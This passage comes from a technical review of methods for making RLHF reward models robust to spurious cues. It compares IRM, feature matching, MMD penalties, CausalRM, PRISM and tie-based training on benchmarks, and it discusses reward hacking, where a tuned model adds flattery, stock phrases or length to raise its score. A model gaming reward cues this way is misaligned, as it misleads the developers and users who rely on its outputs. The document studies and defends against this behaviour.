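| Ordinary training (ERM) | Labels from at least one domain | The features predict the label in the target as they did in training | Relies on any cue that predicted the training labels |
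| Marginal matching | Labels from one domain, unlabeled target answers | The causal features are equally common in every domain | Keeps cues that are equally common, discards causes that are not |
| Weighted matching | Labels from one domain, unlabeled target answers | The right features differ between domains only because label shares do | Leaves in place a cue whose relation to the label has reversed |
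| Conditional matching | Labels from several domains | The causal features are equally common for each label | Discards causes whose frequency differs within a label |
| ICP | Labels from several domains, a list of measured variables | The label responds to its causes in the same way everywhere | Returns nothing, as with randomly ordered comparisons |
| IRM | Labels from several domains, raw text or internal features | One predictor based on the right features is best everywhere | Keeps cues when domains are too few or, in anticausal data, when label shares differ |

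## Tests of both approaches against ordinary training

The proofs and small examples so far show that matching and IRM can fail. Kamath and colleagues, for instance, found a case in which IRMv1 relies on the edit note more than ordinary training does. These results don't show how often such failures happen with real data. In four large benchmarks published between 2020 and 2023, ordinary training usually did about as well as either approach, or better. But none of these benchmarks involved reward models, and few of their datasets are known to contain a cue that helps in training and misleads in testing. IRM has done much better in tests with such a cue.

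### Four large benchmarks

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, pointed out that researchers had tested their methods with different datasets and tuning procedures, sometimes without saying how they chose the settings. To compare methods more fairly, they built DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets that each contain several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They hid each domain in turn, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They tried 20 random settings for each method and repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The matching methods had no unlabeled images from the hidden domain, so they could only match the training domains to each other.

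The table gives accuracy on the hidden domain, averaged over the seven datasets, for three ways of choosing the settings.

| Method | Chosen on the training domains | Chosen on a left-out training domain | Chosen on the hidden domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Adversarial marginal matching | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| Adversarial conditional matching | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |
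| Matching by maximum mean discrepancy | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| Matching of means and covariances (CORAL) | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |

No method improved on ordinary training's average by more than one point. The option in the last column isn't realistic because it uses labels from a domain that is supposed to be unseen.

Colored MNIST, the dataset made to demonstrate IRM, was one of the seven. With settings chosen on the training domains, IRM averaged 51.8% accuracy on this dataset and ordinary training 52.0%. With settings chosen on the hidden domain, IRM reached 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. A network that used only the digit's shape could reach 75%. So IRM could learn mostly from shape, but results on the training domains did not identify the settings that made it do so.

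The edit-note example has the same problem, since checks on new pairs from forums A and B favor the note. Training on A and checking on B doesn't help, because the note still matches more of the votes in B than accuracy does. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

In *WILDS* (2020), Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues collected ten datasets whose domains come from real applications, such as different hospitals, camera traps and product reviewers. They chose settings using labeled data from extra domains outside both the training and test data, which is more help than most developers would have. IRM still scored below ordinary training on eight of the nine datasets where they tried it, and CORAL on seven. IRM was sometimes far behind. It scored 15.1 at recognizing animals at new camera locations, compared with 31.0 for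 ordinary training. Other gaps were small enough to be noise. In predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews, accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile was 52.4% with IRM and 53.8% with ordinary training.

The exception was a dataset of toxic comments, where IRM raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from 56.0% to 66.3%. But the team's version of IRM also sampled small groups more often, and they credit the gain to this sampling.

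A developer who uses DIAL has unlabeled data from the target, which these methods lacked. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight of the datasets. Adversarial matching averaged below ordinary training on all six datasets where they tried it, and so did CORAL. With tumor images from a new hospital, adversarial matching reached 68.4% and ordinary training 82.0%. With satellite images, the two scored almost the same, 34.6% and 34.8%.

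The same adversarial code beat ordinary training on a standard test of transfer from photographs to sketches, so a faulty implementation probably doesn't explain the poor results. The unlabeled tumor images were useful, since a network that first learned general features from them, without any matching, reached 91.4%. The extra Amazon reviews could add little, because even their true labels raised the score only from 54.2% to 56.4%.

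All these datasets kept roughly their original share of each label. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) changed the shares deliberately in *RLSbench*. They started with 56 pairs of source and target domains, covering images, text and tables, and made 560 pairs by varying how common each label was in the target. They then trained more than 30,000 models with 13 methods. When the shares hardly changed, methods that used unlabeled target data often beat training on the source alone. When the shares changed severely, all of these methods except Noisy Student often did worse than source-only training. In Noisy Student, a fully trained network labels the target data and another network learns from those labels.

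Zhao and colleagues' theorem gave reason to expect matching to have trouble, but methods that do no matching also had trouble. Tachet des Combes and colleagues designed their weighted matching specifically for this situation. It improved on plain matching but still often did worse than source-only training in the severe cases.

Garg and colleagues found that two corrections helped. During training, they sampled the source so that every label was equally common, and balanced the target the same way, using the model's current guesses as labels. After training, they multiplied each predicted probability by that label's estimated share in the target, then rescaled the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model trained on balanced data gives an answer a 60% chance of being good, but only 20% of target answers are good. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for good and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for bad, so the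 corrected probability of good is 27%. The corrections often added 2 to 10 points when label shares differed a lot between source and target, and made almost no difference otherwise.

With both corrections, conditional adversarial matching was the best method for tables. For text, the best method was ordinary source-only training followed by the rescaling, without any matching. Of the three data types, text is the closest to a reward model's input, although the rescaling doesn't help with randomly ordered comparisons because each label's share is always half. The study also measured how much accuracy is lost when there are no target labels to decide when to stop training. Stopping at the best source accuracy instead of the best target accuracy lowered target accuracy by about 2 points on images and 8 on tables.

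### Text with a cue that reverses

Since then, the clearest gains over ordinary training have come from experiments in which the researchers knew which cue would fail. DIAL's odd-one-out test is an example for matching. For IRM, the most useful evidence comes from text classification, where the choice of domains matters a great deal.

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when It Works and When It Doesn't*, tested IRM on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Datasets for this task contain well-known shortcuts, such as negation words in the second sentence, which often go with the label "contradiction". The researchers started with artificial data and an artificial shortcut, then used natural data with an artificial shortcut, and finally natural data with natural shortcuts. IRM brought little benefit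 when the domains were the dataset's own genres, but it did better when the researchers constructed domains that differed in how common a known shortcut was.

The theory predicts this result. Fiction and government reports differ in many ways, but if negation signals contradiction equally well in both, IRM does not penalize a model for relying on it.

Grunenwald and colleagues constructed all their domains so that the cue's reliability varied. They used three tasks: predicting whether readers voted a book review helpful, sorting news articles by topic, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. For each task they created a misleading cue in three ways:

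- The label determined the cue. They inserted a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", throughout each text. The word matched the label in 70% of texts in one training domain, 90% in the other and none in the test domain.
- A hidden factor influenced both the label and the inserted word.
- Selection produced the cue. They inserted nothing, but kept mainly the texts in which an existing property agreed with the label. For book reviews this property was the star rating, so most of the helpful reviews in training were positive and most of the unhelpful ones negative. The test set contained only the opposite combinations.

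Each cell gives test accuracy for ordinary training, then for IRMv1.

| Source of the cue | Helpful reviews | News topics | Plot descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden factor | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRMv1 scored higher in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on new texts like those in training. The result for selected reviews is the most relevant to preferences, because the labels come from readers' votes and the star rating is a natural property of the review. But some readers may actually find positive reviews more helpful, in which case the rating is partly a cause of their votes.

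Label noise explains much of IRMv1's advantage. In the news task with inserted words, ordinary training reached 80.7% when all training labels were correct, while IRMv1 ranged from 67.7% to 80.9% depending on the penalty weight λ. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, ordinary training fell to 30.9%, while IRMv1 stayed between 76.6% and 80.5%. Random errors make the real content less predictive, so ordinary training relies more on the inserted word. Human preference labels are also noisy, so the second comparison is more realistic.

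The way Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ weakens their results somewhat. They compared accuracy on test data with the cue reversed, which a developer without target labels can't do. This probably matters little when the cue came from the label or from selection, because IRMv1 then beat ordinary training at nearly every λ they tried. When the cue came from a hidden factor, however, ordinary training beat IRMv1 in the same search in every task and at every noise level, even though the accompanying text describes IRMv1 as consistently better. The three hidden-factor results in the table are therefore less secure than the other six.

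They also tested a cue that was already in the data, gender, using Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labeled by profession and gender. They paired professions in which most people are men with professions in which most are women, such as physician and nurse. They then sampled biographies so that gender matched the profession's majority in 99% of cases in one training domain, 80% in the other, and none in the test set. They also mislabeled a quarter of the training examples so that models would be more likely to rely on gender.

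Test accuracy across ten pairs of professions averaged 43.35% with ordinary training and 78.78% with IRMv1. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies (from 28.3% to 72.3%) than for dissimilar ones such as rapper and nurse (from 58.4% to 85.3%), presumably because gender is less useful when the biographies differ in obvious ways. For attorneys and paralegals, IRMv1 raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still worse than guessing.

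All of these experiments kept a small language model, DistilBERT, frozen and trained only a linear layer on its 768 features. Developers usually adjust the whole network when they train a reward model, and a network with more trainable parameters has more ways to satisfy IRM's penalty while still relying on a spurious cue. The researchers also knew which cue they wanted IRM to reject and made its reliability vary between domains, and most of the cues were words they had inserted. A developer with votes from 18 forums doesn't know which cues are spurious or whether their reliability differs between forums. Still, small differences in reliability were often enough for IRMv1 to start ignoring a cue, though larger ones helped more.

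### Preference tuning in a new domain

Karouzos and colleagues ran the experiments closest to everyday practice, which don't try to remove cues. They tuned language models on preferences from one domain and measured how well the models worked in another. They compared plain imitation of good answers with five methods that use preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO), KTO and ORPO adjust the language model directly from labeled answers, while PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms that use a reward model.

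They combined these methods with several ways of adapting the language model to the target. The model could first imitate answers from the source, the target or both and then learn from source preferences, or it could learn from a larger model's pseudo-labels for the target. The table shows how often a judge model preferred Llama 3.1 8B's news summaries to human-written ones in the move from Reddit posts to news articles.

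| Method | Imitates source and target first | Imitates target first | Pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.3% | 54.9% | 83.4% |
| DPO | 68.5% | 56.8% | 78.5% |
| KTO | 55.4% | 56.4% | 83.0% |
| ORPO | 57.0% | 57.1% | 82.4% |
| PPO | 58.1% | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| GRPO | 60.7% | 63.1% | 80.2% |

The way of adapting generally mattered more than the training method. Pseudo-labels gave the best result in five of the six rows by a wide margin, and a tenth of them worked about as well as the full set. Without adaptation, high scores in the source domain did not always carry over to the target. DPO trained only on Reddit data won 89.9% of comparisons on Reddit posts but 58.1% on news. GRPO trained on the same data won 62.6% on Reddit and 58.8% on news, so the two methods did about equally well on news despite a 27-point gap on Reddit.

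A second task used the Stanford Human Preferences data, with an engineering forum as the source and a cooking forum as the target. Changing the domain seemed to do almost no harm. After imitating answers from the engineering forum, Llama won 60.7% of comparisons on engineering questions and 60.1% on cooking questions. But Karouzos and colleagues read the answers and found that models tuned on engineering data often wrote about cooking like engineers. Asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, one model gave a long explanation about stopping fat from smoking and catching fire. The judge often rated such answers as helpful, though cooks might disagree.

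The same problem affects the comparison of methods. If the larger model that supplies the pseudo-labels and the judge both favor a certain style, a model that copies this style will win more often, whether or not people like the style. Karouzos and colleagues also didn't test feature matching or IRM, so their results can't show whether DIAL would have closed as much of the gap as pseudo-labels did.

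### Do benchmarks contain reversing cues?

IRM did very well against reversed cues but poorly on DomainBed and WILDS, and the choice of benchmarks may explain the difference. Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that many popular benchmarks can't measure the benefit of removing spurious cues, because the cues don't change enough between training and testing to reduce accuracy. They pointed to "accuracy on the line", a pattern in which the models that are most accurate in the training domains are also the most accurate in the test domain. If spurious cues failed in the test domain, the models that had gained most from them in training should do badly there.

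The edit-note example shows both situations. The model in the middle row follows accuracy on a random half of the pairs and the note on the other half.

| Model | Forum A | Forum B | Forum C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follows each on half of pairs | 82.5% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| Follows the note | 90% | 80% | 10% |

If a benchmark trained models on A and tested them on B, the note-following model would rank first, and any method that removed the note would score lower. Testing on C reverses the ranking. This would happen even if the note's correlation with votes didn't reverse, because a model that follows accuracy does better whenever the note agrees with fewer than 75% of votes.

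Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who created DomainBed, support part of this argument. They wrote that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain changes the images but probably gives no information about an image's label. They also doubted that anyone should expect a network trained only on photographs to recognize cartoons.

A reasonable defense of the benchmarks is that cues may rarely reverse in practice. If so, a method that gives up accuracy to guard against reversals is a poor choice, and a benchmark full of reversals would make it look better than it is. WILDS took its domains from real applications, and ordinary training lost a lot of accuracy in them, but IRM and CORAL didn't recover it. The accuracy pattern isn't conclusive either, because models that differ mainly in how well they have learned the causal features will also do well in both domains or badly in both.

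For reward models, though, reversals are a realistic concern. Movva and colleagues found that jokes and refusals are each preferred in some datasets and dispreferred in others, although some of these reversals may reflect real differences in taste. Reinforcement learning also causes failures, because the language model learns to add whatever raises its score. For example, once every answer ends with a thank-you note, the note no longer helps predict which answers are better.

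### Do causal features transfer better?

Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt raised a more basic objection in 2024. They took 16 prediction tasks with tabular data, on subjects such as health, employment and education, and picked out the features that plausibly cause each outcome. In every task, models that used all the features were more accurate than models restricted to the causal ones, in both familiar and new domains. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when they moved to a new domain.

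This is strong evidence against the general claim that causal features predict better in new domains. One would also expect this result if the domains resembled forums A and B. The effects of an outcome contain information about it, which remains useful for prediction as long as their relation to the outcome stays roughly the same. The list of causes may also be incomplete, and other features can then partly substitute for the missing ones.

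The guarantee of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues concerns the worst case, so causal features can do worse in 16 ordinary cases without contradicting it. But a developer who expects only mild changes between domains has little reason to accept worse performance in exchange for that guarantee. Someone who wants to predict votes in forum B should use the note.

Nastl and Hardt's tests measured prediction on data that people had already collected, so they don't show which features are safe to optimize. People don't answer surveys to exploit a model that predicts employment from their responses, but reinforcement learning changes a language model's answers to raise the reward model's score. Adding a thank-you note might raise that score, but unlike making the answer more accurate, it would not please more readers.

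### Testing which features a model uses

For the same reason, accuracy in the target domain can't show that a model has found the causes of preferences. In forum C, a model that reverses the note beats one that follows accuracy. Two models can also pick the same winner in every pair while giving the note different weights. And a model with the right features may score badly because tastes differ between domains.

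A more direct test is to edit only the suspected cue in an answer and see whether the score changes. Moving the note from one answer to the other would change the scores of the reward model trained on forum A, but not those of a model that uses accuracy alone. A developer should also edit the causal feature, because a model that gives every answer the same score would pass the test on the note.

Grunenwald and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the sentiment of film reviews. In 5% of training reviews, they replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman or Adam Sandler. They used Freeman for positive reviews and Sandler for negative ones, always in one training domain and 85% of the time in the other. They tested on each review in its original form, with the name that matched its sentiment, and with the name that didn't.

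| Test reviews | Ordinary training | IRMv1, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name matches the sentiment | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name is misleading | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| All versions together | 73.9% | 70.4% |

Ordinary training has better overall accuracy, but across the separate rows its accuracy varies by almost 30 points with the actor's name, compared with 5.5 points for IRMv1. IRMv1's disadvantages include a loss of about 4 points on the original reviews. A weaker penalty, with λ = 10, gave the best overall accuracy at 74.5%, but a misleading name still lowered that model's accuracy by 14.6 points on average, compared with 18.6 for ordinary training. A developer who chose λ by overall accuracy would therefore keep most of the dependence on actors' names.

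Even the average effect of an edit can be misleading. With λ = 100, a misleading name caused an average drop of only 4.9 points. But negative reviews lost 14.8 points when Freeman's name appeared in them, while positive reviews gained 5.1 points from Sandler's. The average drop was small because these effects partly canceled out, not because the model had learned to ignore the names. The earlier flattery example has the same loophole, and looking at each kind of answer separately closes it.

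Edits of this kind show what the model responds to. Testing whether people respond to the same thing requires showing them the edited answers too, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. Comparing the two sets of responses is the closest available check on whether a reward model has learned the causes of preferences, but it covers only the properties that researchers thought to edit.

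## Reward models trained against named cues or on edited answers

A developer who already suspects a particular cue doesn't need a second forum to expose it. The developer can name the cue and train the reward model to give scores that don't depend on it, or change the cue in existing answers and train on the edited versions. Grunenwald and colleagues made a similar change when they swapped actors' names to test a finished model. Both training methods add a judgment about what should not affect the score, which votes and domain labels lack. In the edit-note example, votes from forum A can be enough to recover accuracy once that judgment is added.

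### Matching scores across values of a cue

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, put the mathematics of domain matching to a different use. They apply maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to groups of answers that differ in a named cue. For a cue such as length, they first sort the answers into bins, for example ten ranges of length. If P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m, the objective is to minimize

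average of −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) + λ × sum over pairs of bins of MMD(P_m, P_m′).

The training loss combines the usual Bradley-Terry loss with a term that is zero when the scores have the same distribution in every bin. Someone has to choose the cue, and any cue that nobody names stays in the model. A footnote in the paper says that "true" causality here means what the user believes to be true.

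The goal is counterfactual invariance, meaning that changing the cue in an answer would not change its score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence between score and cue is "merely a necessary condition" for this. The penalty would miss a model in which flattery raised some scores and lowered others but left the overall distribution of scores unchanged.

They tested an unconditional version, which matches the scores of all answers across bins, and a conditional version, which does this separately for preferred and rejected answers. The choice can matter a lot, as the edit note example illustrates. In forum A, 70% of answers with a note are accurate, compared with 30% of those without one. A score that tracked only accuracy would therefore be higher on average for answers with notes, so the unconditional version would penalize it, even though adding a note to an answer would not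 change that answer's score. Any score based on these two features that meets the unconditional requirement exactly is the same for both answers in every pair, so it cannot predict which one people prefer.

However, 75% of winning answers and 25% of losing answers are accurate, whether or not they carry a note. The conditional version therefore accepts accuracy and rejects the note, using votes from a single forum. It works because the note is an effect of the vote. Wang and Veitch's analysis also favors conditional matching in this case.

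To test the method on sycophancy, Wang and colleagues used questions in which the user suggests the correct answer but expresses doubt. They added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred answer with 80% probability and the rejected one with 20%. They trained Llama 3 8B by reinforcement learning and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. In another test, the model classified Yelp restaurant reviews and IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. All the positive training reviews mentioned one concept, such as food or music, so the concept became a misleading cue.

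| Reward model | Prompts where all 50 answers had the phrase | Yelp accuracy | IMDB accuracy | IMDB bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% | 70.1% | 73.9% | 18.2 |
| Unconditional | 62.64% | 97.7% | 88.0% | 11.7 |
| Conditional | 19.78% | 98.6% | 57.6% | 6.2 |

The review figures are averages over three concepts, each calculated on reviews that mention it. Bias measures how strongly the concept shifts the predictions in either direction, and zero is ideal.

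The drop from 92.67% to 19.78% is large, but the user was right in every prompt, so the phrase was always true and an honest model could have started every answer with it. The experiment shows that the penalty can suppress a stock phrase, which is easier than stopping a model from agreeing with false beliefs.

On IMDB, the conditional version had the least bias, but it was 16 points less accurate than the ordinary model and not much better than guessing. Low bias without good accuracy is not evidence of success, because a model that guesses at random also has a bias near zero. The unconditional version did better, with less bias and higher accuracy than the ordinary model. Wang and colleagues leave the reasons for this trade-off to future work.

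A test on demographic discrimination also gave mixed results. Conversations were sorted into 60 bins by age, gender and race. An average measure of discrimination in the resulting models fell from 0.121 to 0.084 with the conditional version and to 0.058 with the unconditional one. But when a person's name was the only hint of their gender, gender discrimination rose from 0.181 to 0.264 with the conditional version.

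### When length and quality go together

To test for length bias, Wang and colleagues trained 60 models with different settings of their method and compared them with 56 that used an ordinary reward model, most with an explicit length penalty. Both versions of their method reached higher win rates. As λ increased, the reward models also ranked shorter answers higher. The paper presents this as a reduction in bias, but it could also be an overcorrection, since careful writers may produce answers that are both longer and better.

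Suppose 70% of long answers are accurate but only 30% of short ones are. A score that tracked accuracy alone would be counterfactually invariant to length, because padding an answer would not change its score. But long answers would score higher on average, and the unconditional version would penalize the model for this difference. Counterfactual invariance requires the score to be independent of length only under the paper's causal diagram, in which the features unaffected by length are also statistically unrelated to it.

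The conditional version doesn't solve this problem. Suppose developers pair answers at random, and voters pick the more accurate answer 75% of the time and toss a coin when the two are equally accurate. Then 80% of the long winners are accurate, but only 42% of the short winners are, so the scores of long and short winners would differ too.

To satisfy the unconditional penalty, a model would have to make its scores statistically independent of length by marking answers down for being long. For instance, it could spread accurate long answers over the top 70% of its scale and accurate short answers over the top 30%. This was harmless when the two groups were separate domains, because their answers were never compared. But when long and short answers respond to the same prompt, an inaccurate short answer would outscore an accurate long one in about 16% of pairs with one of each. A smaller λ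 limits this damage but also leaves more of any real length bias in place.

### Separating causal features from the rest

Naming every cue in advance is difficult, so other methods try to divide a reward model's features into causal and spurious ones during training. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, call their version CausalRM. It turns the language model's features into two shorter vectors, one of 128 numbers for causal features and one of 512 for everything else. The reward head receives only the causal vector. Several other terms in the objective shape the division:

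- A decoder has to reconstruct the original features from the two vectors together, so that they don't lose too much information.
- A penalty on each vector limits how much information it can carry.
- An adversarial head tries to predict the preferred answer from the non-causal vector. A gradient reversal layer, the same device as in domain-adversarial training, trains that vector to make the prediction fail.

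The adversarial head strips the non-causal vector of features that predict preferences. But spurious cues such as the edit note also predict preferences in the training data. If the non-causal vector contained the note, training would push it out, and the preference loss would reward including it in the causal vector. CausalRM would therefore classify the note as a cause, because its objective doesn't distinguish features that influence a vote from features that only predict it.

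Yang and colleagues prove that the causal features can be recovered, but the proof assumes that there are several environments that differ only in their spurious features, and that the learned causal features have the same distribution in all of them. The training objective doesn't use environments, so it cannot make these distributions match. The theorem also requires anything that depends on the spurious features to be more common in some environments than in others. The edit note violates this condition because half of the answers in every forum carry one.

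The experiments went better than this analysis suggests. In a test on mathematics, the team grouped correct solutions by length and compared the groups' average scores. Since all the solutions were correct, a good model's averages should be about equal. The standard deviation of the averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for Wang and colleagues' penalty with length as the named cue, and 0.12 for ODIN, an earlier method that gives length its own reward head.

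For dialogue, they put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in HH-RLHF. They then tested on pairs where the phrase appeared with 30% probability regardless of preference. The ordinary reward model's accuracy was 59.2%, down from 70.6% when trained and tested on unaltered data, while CausalRM's fell from 72.3% to 70.6%. Wang and colleagues' penalty, with the phrase as the named cue, reached 67.1%.

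It is unclear why CausalRM did not rely on the phrase. If the team added it to each answer independently, the answer with the phrase was the preferred one in 94% of the training pairs where only one answer had it. Removing the adversarial head lowered the score in this test by 3.3 points, and using a single vector instead of two lowered it by 3.8. Removing the limits on information from both vectors lowered it by 24.6 points, but also lowered the mathematics score by about 10 points, where no phrase was added, so this change may simply have made training unstable.

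A model could also pass both tests by responding too little to anything. To rule this out, Yang and colleagues changed only the final answer in mathematical solutions. When they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, the score fell in 86.1% of cases for CausalRM and 65.0% for the ordinary model. When they replaced a wrong answer with a correct one, the score rose in 86.6% of cases for CausalRM and 63.7% for the ordinary model. This is good evidence that CausalRM responds to correctness, at least where the final answer determines it.

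CausalRM's advantage was smaller in new domains. After training on HH-RLHF, it averaged 62.3% on four other dialogue datasets, compared with 59.7% for the ordinary model. But on the Reddit votes in the Stanford Human Preferences data, it scored 53.9% and the ordinary model 54.2%, both barely above chance.

### What the identifiability proofs assume

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, ask when the right features can be recovered. They assume that hidden variables generate the text and prove one result for a known cue and another for an unknown one.

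In the known case, the developer records a cue S for each text, such as its length or whether it contains a certain phrase. S needs only two values. The text must determine the hidden variables uniquely, and the probability of any event that involves the spurious variables must change with S. Under these assumptions, a model that reproduces the distribution of texts and cues can recover all the hidden variables that are independent of S. It may encode them differently, but it keeps all their information and includes none from the spurious variables.

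The definition of "spurious" includes every hidden variable that is statistically dependent on S. In forum A, accuracy correlates with the note, so the method would treat accuracy as spurious and discard it. The guarantee would still hold, but for a representation that lacks the most important feature. The unconditional penalty causes the same loss, and a better algorithm would not prevent it.

The result for unknown cues uses differences between annotators. Each annotator's reward depends on a subset of the hidden variables, and the method recovers the variables that all annotators share. For example, if one annotator cares about accuracy, clarity and jargon, and another about accuracy, clarity and jokes, the method recovers accuracy and clarity. The proof requires each annotator's reward to be a weighted sum of the hidden variables, with enough variety in the weights. The shared variables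 also match the legitimate features only if every annotator responds to all the legitimate features and no spurious feature influences every annotator.

Ng and colleagues say that both of these conditions on annotators are necessary, but preference data can violate either. An annotator who cannot spot an error in a proof doesn't respond to correctness, so correctness would drop out of the shared set. Most people probably rate an answer higher when it tells them they are right, and if all the annotators do so, the method would count affirmation as a legitimate feature. Because the method treats a feature as spurious unless every annotator responds to it, it would also discard a good reason that only a minority consider.

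The experiments cover only known cues. A network learns to compress texts into two sets of variables and reconstruct the texts from both, with an extra penalty that keeps one set independent of the cue. A reward model then learns from that set alone. On artificial data with known hidden variables, the recovered and true variables predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect.

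On text, they varied how strongly a misleading cue went with the preferred answer in the test data, and recorded each model's worst accuracy.

| Reward model | Sycophantic phrase | Concept in shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues' method | 63% | 60% |
| Wang and colleagues' penalty | 54% | 34% |
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

The sycophancy data included prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer, so this was a fairer test than Wang and colleagues' own. The improvement is clear, but 63% and 60% are still low for a choice between two answers. All the models used BERT, a small language model from 2018. The penalty might work better with a larger model, as it did in the original paper.

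### Several named cues at once

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalize several cues together. Their method, PRISM, changes the loss on each comparison to

−log σ( Δr − λ₁ × K ) + λ₂ × sum over cues of (correlation between score and cue)².

Δr is the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. K measures how similar the two answers' cue values are, from nearly 0 when they are very different to 1 when they are identical. If the values are similar, the model needs a wider gap between the scores to reach the same loss, so these pairs count for more in training. The effect is small, since λ₁ never exceeds 0.1. For a score difference of 1.10, the largest possible adjustment raises the loss from 0.29 to 0.31. The last term, calculated across a batch of answers, discourages scores that rise or fall with a cue.

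The researchers choose the cues. Simple code measures length and the variety of words, and GPT-4o rates sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness from 0 to 10. Treating helpfulness as a shortcut is a mistake, because it is one of the main things people want from an answer. If the correlation penalty worked perfectly, the reward model's scores would have no linear relation to helpfulness, though the small weights presumably prevent that.

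PRISM scored 87.8 on RewardBench, a set of comparisons for testing reward models, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary reward model of the same size and 87.0 for the best competing method. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong answers, it averaged 71.0%, and the next best model averaged 70.1%. Its scores there had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. But on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where style favors the wrong answer, PRISM was right only 46.9% of the time, compared with 90.6% on the easy pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and one of the other models reached 53.0%. Style therefore still misled the model within pairs, despite the near-zero correlations across the whole benchmark. Ye and colleagues report no error bars, so the gaps of less than one point may be noise.

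### Borrowed and rewritten answers

Changing the training data can remove the need to list cues. In *RRM* (2024), Tianqi Liu and colleagues add answers borrowed from other prompts in the same preference dataset. They label the prompt's own answers as better than borrowed ones, which don't address the question, and label two borrowed answers as a tie, even if one is longer or better formatted. A model that scores one borrowed answer above another must be using something unrelated to the question, and training on ties discourages this.

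This method treats anything that raises an answer's score regardless of the prompt as spurious. This general rule catches unnamed cues, including the edit note, which looks the same under any question. It would miss agreement with a user's false belief, since whether an answer agrees depends on what the user wrote. It also discourages the reward model from using some legitimate qualities. For example, instructions for making a weapon are dangerous after any prompt, but the method treats two answers borrowed from other prompts as a tie even if only one contains such instructions.

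Liu and colleagues report that the added pairs raised a nine-billion-parameter model's RewardBench accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%. PRISM's score of 87.8 is higher, but Ye and colleagues started from a different language model, so the comparison is little evidence about which method is better.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that trains reward models on edited answers. A language model first lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as accuracy or completeness. It then rewrites answers to make one of these qualities better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome also adds pairs that differ mainly in features outside the list and labels them as ties. Ng and colleagues describe the aim as teaching the difference between real improvements and superficial changes of style.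 Srivastava and colleagues report gains of up to 5.4 points in average accuracy on RewardBench.

Crome thus requires a list of causes instead of a list of cues. Training on ties can reduce the reward model's reliance on cues nobody thought of, but it may also reduce reliance on a legitimate quality missing from the list. The language model that writes the list largely determines which qualities count as causes, and its own preferences can affect both the list and the rewrites. If it also makes the prose smoother whenever it adds a missing fact, the reward model may learn to reward smooth prose.

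### Selecting which ties to use

In a tie, two answers have the same quality but differ in a spurious cue, and either can be the winner with equal probability. If m is the difference between their scores, the average loss is

−½ × [ log σ(m) + log σ(−m) ].

The loss on a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal. The reward model from forum A scores an answer 2.20 points higher with the note than without it, so its loss on a tie between these two versions is 1.20. If a developer adds as many such ties as there are votes, the best fit changes from 1.10 × X1 + 2.20 × X2 to about 0.91 × X1 + 0.74 × X2. The model's predictions then follow accuracy, and its error rate in forum C falls from 90% to 25%. The note keeps some weight, though, and reinforcement learning could still exploit it. Adding more ties moves that weight closer to zero.

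Training on many ties takes a lot of compute, so Moya and colleagues try to get most of the benefit from fewer. Their method, Selective Tie Learning, first trains a model on the original comparisons. It then edits the spurious features of preferred answers to create candidate ties, selects some of them, and trains a new model on the original comparisons and the selected ties.

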